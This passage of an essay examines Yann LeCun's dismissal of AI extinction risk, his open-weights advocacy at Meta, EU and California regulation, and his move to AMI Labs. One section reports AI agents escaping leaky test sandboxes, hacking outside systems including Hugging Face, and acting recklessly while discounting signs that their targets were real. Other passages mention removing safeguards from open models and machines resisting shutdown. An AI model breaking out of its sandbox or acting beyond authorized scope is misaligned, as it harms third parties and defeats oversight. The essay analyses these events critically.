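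The argument for diversity does not depend on how Meta makes money. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, told Goldman that the open-source community needs Llama, but acknowledged that "corporate realities" would distort what Zuckerberg said about it. But the argument for diversity does not show that companies should release their most powerful models, since somewhat weaker ones could also support many different assistants. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work, took roughly this position. He told Goldman that he was not against open models but did not think it appropriate to keep releasing ever more powerful ones.

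LeCun answered that openness improves security, because it speeds up progress and keeps malicious users behind everyone else. If someone did build a dangerous system, he told TIME, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He cited a RAND Corporation study as showing that current models do not make it easier to plan a biological attack, though he accepted that future systems were "a different story". The study found only that plans made with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans made without one.

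TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies keep order because they have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. The comparison did not help him much, because he was conceding that wide access to weapons can do great harm even where the police are better armed. Defenders may also need far more time than attackers. Even if an AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to make and distribute it.

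The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this with their copies. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, a risk that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 specifically mentioned. Takedown requests had already achieved little with the first LLaMA. Licences also offer limited protection. David Evan Harris, a former manager in Meta's responsible AI team, told Nover that the only enforcement is the threat of a lawsuit.

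A company that withholds a harmless model can release it a year later, losing a year's benefits, but it cannot take back a dangerous model once it has released it. This difference may not matter much if the worst result is more spam and fraud, and LeCun's concern about monopoly could reasonably outweigh it. It matters enormously if a future model could help to kill millions of people or could escape human control.

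LeCun's case for releasing even human-level systems relies on his low estimate of catastrophic risk, but his case for releasing the models of 2023 does not, because they were too weak to pose such a risk. Meta's interest is therefore most relevant to his argument about human-level systems, where the evidence is thinnest and readers depend most on his judgement. LeCun also told Fast Company that AI assistants should be open source and transparent, but Meta had kept Llama 2's training data secret and restricted its biggest competitors' use of the model.

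### The quarrel over the EU AI Act

In November 2023 the European Union was completing its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted the law to cover foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that many products can be built on. France, Germany and Italy unexpectedly refused. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reports that they wanted the makers of these models to regulate themselves, with stricter rules only for high-risk applications. LeCun likewise favoured regulating products but not research and development.

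Meyer suspected that the governments were protecting national companies. France had Mistral, a start-up that released open weights. Cédric O, a co-founder who had been the French digital minister until 2022, handled its lobbying. Tegmark told O on X that former officeholders should stay out of political activity related to their old portfolio. LeCun defended O, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of LeCun (Marcus, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*).

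Mistral competed with Meta, so LeCun was not simply defending his employer's product. But rules for foundation models would have applied to both companies. A month earlier, he had condemned the heads of rival companies for corporate lobbying. His defence of O suggests he objected more to what those companies were lobbying for than to lobbying itself.

In December, negotiators reached a political agreement on the EU AI Act that included rules for foundation models, sometimes called general-purpose AI. LeCun complained that they had been "Added late in the text". In *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, Marcus called this a flagrant lie and wrote that foundation models had entered the discussion in mid-May 2022, in a proposal from the French government.

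The legislative history mostly supports Marcus, with some complications:

- **April 2021:** the European Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI.
- **November 2021:** a draft by Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, mentioned general-purpose AI, mainly to limit the obligations on it.
- **May 2022:** France, which had taken over the chair, proposed obligations for such systems.
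- **June 2023:** the Parliament adopted its position, with separate rules for "foundation models" under that name.
- **December 2023:** negotiators settled the final scheme, with extra duties for the most powerful models.

The subject was therefore at least two years old when LeCun called it a late addition, and it was first mentioned about six months earlier than Marcus thought. LeCun's phrase is accurate only for the final scheme, or in the sense that the original proposal lacked such rules. It was misleading in a way that suited Meta, but Marcus did not show that LeCun knew it was wrong, which the word "lie" requires.

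### California's SB 1047

The same disagreement arose again in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans against catastrophic harm, and to remain able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to comply led to such harm.

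Meta told Wiener in a letter that the bill would discourage open release by holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. LeCun also argued that the law should regulate applications and not the underlying technology, and he wrote on X that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks. Meta's objection didn't require a position on extinction, but LeCun used his scientific opinion about extinction to oppose a bill his employer was also fighting. This is the clearest case in these years of his two disputed views serving Meta together.

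The fight also tested LeCun's theory of regulatory capture, which implies that companies with closed models should welcome costly rules. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, after obtaining amendments, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

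## Leaving Meta, and what he has said since, 2025–26

While Meta was giving away its best models, LeCun's opinions and the company's policy were hard to tell apart. Meta changed that policy in 2025, and in November LeCun announced that he was leaving. What he has done since is better evidence of his independence than most of what he did in 2023 and 2024, although he soon had his own company to promote.

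### How Meta became less open

In July 2025, a year after his open letter in favour of open source, Zuckerberg set out new plans in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He still wanted to share AI's benefits widely, but wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases.

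Since 2023, Zuckerberg had reserved the right to keep models closed, and Meta now began to do so. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that the Llama models had disappointed Silicon Valley. Meta hired new researchers, formed a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and prioritized models it could keep proprietary and charge for. This weakened the commercial case for openness that Zuckerberg had made to investors in 2023, because a company that charges for its best model loses sales by giving it away.

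Meta now releases the weights of some good models but keeps its best ones closed. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also promised to let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releases. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, which developers can use through Meta's servers but cannot download. Three days later Meta released the weights of a weaker model with 816 billion parameters. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

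Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons for generally not opening the most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta may also gain a regulatory advantage. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, noted that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models rewards opening a weaker model while keeping the most advanced one closed.

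Meta's public arguments changed less than its practice. On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published a case for open models and persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting them, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* points out that OpenAI sells closed models, so signing evidently did not commit a company to opening its own. In his August essay Zuckerberg still warned against putting control of AI in a few hands, which had been LeCun's main argument for years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, who agreed that open-source AI is important but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems.

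LeCun continued to argue for open models after Meta retreated from them. At VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, in June 2026, he repeated his argument that people will get their information through AI assistants, and that without a variety of assistants built on an open model "democracy is in big trouble". When Levy remarked that people no longer saw Meta as the company carrying the torch for openness, LeCun replied, "Carrying the PyTorch," a pun on the free machine-learning software created by Meta's researchers. According to French Tech Journal, he was also promoting Project Tapestry, a plan for organisations around the world to train a shared model by federated learning, which lets each keep its own data.

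So LeCun still believed in openness after Meta was no longer fully committed to it and no longer paid him. But he does not seem to have left because of open weights.

### The departure

LeCun told Levy why he left. His research on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, had the support of Zuckerberg and Bosworth. But in 2025 Zuckerberg created a unit called TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the group that built Llama, and FAIR's work began to shift toward the new unit's short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting publications, and LeCun had long treated the freedom to publish as a condition of doing research in industry.

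Other accounts agree about the company's direction. Storyboard18 describes a reorganisation that favoured commercial AI products. DoNews' *杨立昆*, a Chinese digest of news about LeCun, records that Meta cut 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025. LeCun distanced himself from the Llama project at that time. The digest also mentions speculation that he resented reporting to a much younger manager.

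On 19 November he told colleagues in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). In a public post that day, which Channels TV (2025) quoted, he said his new company would continue the research programme he had pursued with colleagues for several years. He called the creation of FAIR his proudest non-technical achievement.

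He was less polite in January 2026. DoNews summarises remarks in which he called Meta's AI strategy too conservative, said its new leadership lacked research experience, and blamed manipulated tests of Llama 4 for his division's loss of standing. By June he was telling Levy that he had good relations with Zuckerberg and Bosworth. The January remarks show that he was willing to embarrass Meta once he had left. If he had been hiding a fear of extinction to please his employer, this would have been a natural time to mention it, but he did not revise his view of the danger.

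It is less clear how completely he and Meta separated. Bloomberg's source said Meta planned to partner with the new company but was still settling the details, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* also reports that Meta would remain a partner. No announcement of a final agreement is easy to find. If the companies did reach an agreement, LeCun may still gain from Meta's goodwill, though much less directly than when it paid his salary.

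### AMI Labs

The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs or AMI Labs, builds world models. Smith (2025) described its aim as AI that understands physics and keeps a persistent memory. The company's approach builds on a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). Unlike an LLM, which predicts text, a JEPA system predicts an abstract description of a scene, so it can ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The longer-term plan is for a machine to use such predictions to compare possible actions and choose the ones that best meet its objective.

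LeCun is executive chairman of AMI, and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion in seed funding at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Samsung. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) called it one of the best-funded contrarian bets in AI. At a Paris conference in July, LeCun said that LLMs were useful but would not lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

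He came close to acquiring another financial interest that month. A new venture capital firm, Extelligence Invest, named him as a partner, but the fund collapsed within eight hours over undisclosed "exclusive relationships" (Dina, 2026, *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours*).

### His statements of 2026 beside those of 2023

LeCun renewed his accusation of regulatory capture a few days before he confirmed that he was leaving. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model in a largely automated spying campaign, and US senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. LeCun replied on X that Murphy was "being played" by people who wanted rules that would eliminate open models.

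In the spring of 2026 he turned to AI's effect on jobs. He warned people not to listen to chief executives on the subject, and in one post he told them not to listen to him either. This was an unusual concession from him that expertise in building AI does not make someone an expert on its social effects. He has not been as modest about extinction, although that question also depends on how companies and governments behave. By his own rule about vested interests, listeners should also discount what he says about the danger of AI, because he is the executive chairman of an AI company.

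His fullest recent statements on the danger come from the conversation at VivaTech, an interview published on 1 October, and a press event in Seoul on 12 October. The interview appears in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), and *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) covers the Seoul event. The table compares these statements with what he said in 2023.

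| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Not worried, because he had a design that people could control | Not worried "at all" about extinction (Forlini); takeover is science fiction (박) |
| Speed of progress | A sudden leap to superhuman AI is a myth | Progress is gradual and spread over many fields, so no such AI can suddenly appear (박) |
| Comparison with aircraft | Asking how to make AI safe is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930 | With proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박) |
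| What LLMs can do | They are a dead end and will disappear within five years | They are superhuman at translation and some coding, but no path to human-level intelligence (French Tech Journal) |
| Safety of LLMs | "Intrinsically unsafe" | Developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers (박) |
| Why others warn | Executives want regulatory capture, and worried professors help them without meaning to | Anthropic is lobbying against open source (French Tech Journal); its chief executive is "deluded" (Forlini) |

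LeCun still dismisses existential risk from AI, if anything more confidently than before, but several of his reasons have changed. His timescale had shortened before he left Meta. In 2017 he thought human-level machines were decades away, but by December 2024, according to DoNews, he was saying that general AI would take at least five or six years. In 2023 he had based much of his reassurance on the fact that nobody had a design for human-level AI. A much shorter estimate should have made him somewhat more concerned, unless his dismissal depended entirely on his other arguments.

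He has also softened his position on LLMs. In June he described them as a technology for spreading knowledge, like the printing press, not for generating it. In Seoul four months later he said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, "except" in mathematics and software development. In the meantime, OpenAI had announced that an internal model was behind advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. The exception is large because writing software is how AI gets built, and it is also the skill an AI system would need to break into other computers.

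LeCun no longer explains his opponents' motives in an entirely consistent way. At VivaTech he said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". The following month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. According to Axios, he stopped short of supporting a blanket ban on open weights, so LeCun's description went further than Amodei's public proposal. Then in October LeCun told Forlini that warnings from Amodei and Altman were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and attributed Amodei's to delusion. The marketing remark is compatible with the lobbying charge, because a company might accept bad publicity in exchange for favourable regulation. But calling Amodei deluded implies that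 he believes his own warnings, whereas in 2023 LeCun had accused him of lobbying for protection from competitors.

### The agents that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Meta had at least one such incident too. In the Fortune article, LeCun used the phrase "zero concerns" about these incidents, though the headline applied it to human extinction. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", said that many labs did not understand cybersecurity, and called the incidents "totally preventable".

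This view has considerable merit. The testers had asked the models to break into computers, so we can explain what happened without supposing that the models wanted power or freedom. Engineers can also repair a leaky test environment. But in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its own models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

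But even if LeCun is right about the cause, the incidents are awkward for his older argument. He describes agents that did harm by pursuing exactly the task people had given them, which is close to what Russell warned of in 2019. LeCun had relied on competent designers and on sandboxes, but some of the world's best-funded laboratories have now built sandboxes that he calls horribly designed. Calling the harm "preventable" does not rescue his forecast, which was that the people in charge would prevent it.

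The damage was small, and laboratories may learn from it, as he has always said they would. Still, it seems reasonable to expect a bad result for the sandbox plan to lower his confidence a little, but he reported no concern.

### Whether he exchanged one interest for another

LeCun's company gains if investors and customers believe that LLMs are limited and that the machines he designs will be controllable. An obvious objection is that he has replaced one conflict of interest with another, so we can learn little from his unchanged opinion.

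On the limits of LLMs, the order of events counts against the objection. He already thought LLMs were limited in 2023, when that view was inconvenient for Meta, and AMI exists because he held it. The view is now harder to abandon, though, since changing his mind would undermine a company worth $3.5 billion.

The argument that LeCun's business interests shape his views is stronger on the question of whether AI can be controlled. The controllable architecture he proposed in 2023 was untested, and he now chairs AMI, a company whose purpose is to build it. A system that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks those that best achieve an objective is also the kind of machine in Russell's argument about the coffee robot. If LeCun conceded that such machines might resist being switched off, he would be casting doubt on AMI's future products. The same concession would do less harm to a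 chatbot maker's business.

However, LeCun also has an incentive to warn about LLMs, since he could try to win customers from their makers by saying that LLMs are dangerous and his own systems are not. He had argued in 2023 that LLMs are dangerous, but in Seoul, when that argument would have helped AMI, he said that developers could make the models' answers safe. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he says whatever suits his current business.

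It fits better with the broader stake in the AI industry that he has had since 2013. Fear of AI could lead to restrictions on research and make investors nervous, which would hurt AMI as it would have hurt Meta. He told Forlini that the warnings were bad for the industry. His departure tested whether his views depended on Meta, but he has had a stake in the industry whenever he has spoken at length about extinction.

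LeCun's new backers are unlikely to challenge his dismissal of existential risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia invested in AMI and sells chips to most of the industry, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang, like LeCun, attributes other AI leaders' warnings to hidden motives. Nvidia has little reason to fund someone who wants AI development to slow down, so investors may now be favoring optimists, as Meta may have done.

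Habit and reputation, like money, can keep a person from changing his mind. LeCun has publicly dismissed these fears since 2014, and much of his public reputation now rests on that. To change his mind now, he would have to admit that he had wrongly reassured the public for more than a decade and that people he called deluded had a point. That would be embarrassing even though he no longer has colleagues at Meta to explain it to. If Meta did influence his beliefs in the early years, habit and reputation could have preserved the effect long after he stopped needing Meta's approval. His consistency since November 2025 is therefore evidence against the theory that he was reciting a company line, but much weaker evidence about how he formed his beliefs.

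Some scientists with different careers sound much like LeCun. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works at Inria, a French public research institute, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" a week before LeCun spoke in Seoul. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that letting such talk dominate the discourse was very harmful. Jordan shows, as Mitchell did in 2023, that a serious researcher can reject the alarm without running an AI company. But Jordan objects to the idea of superintelligence itself, whereas LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence and is trying to build them. LeCun therefore has to show that people could control such machines, and Jordan's scepticism does little to support that claim.
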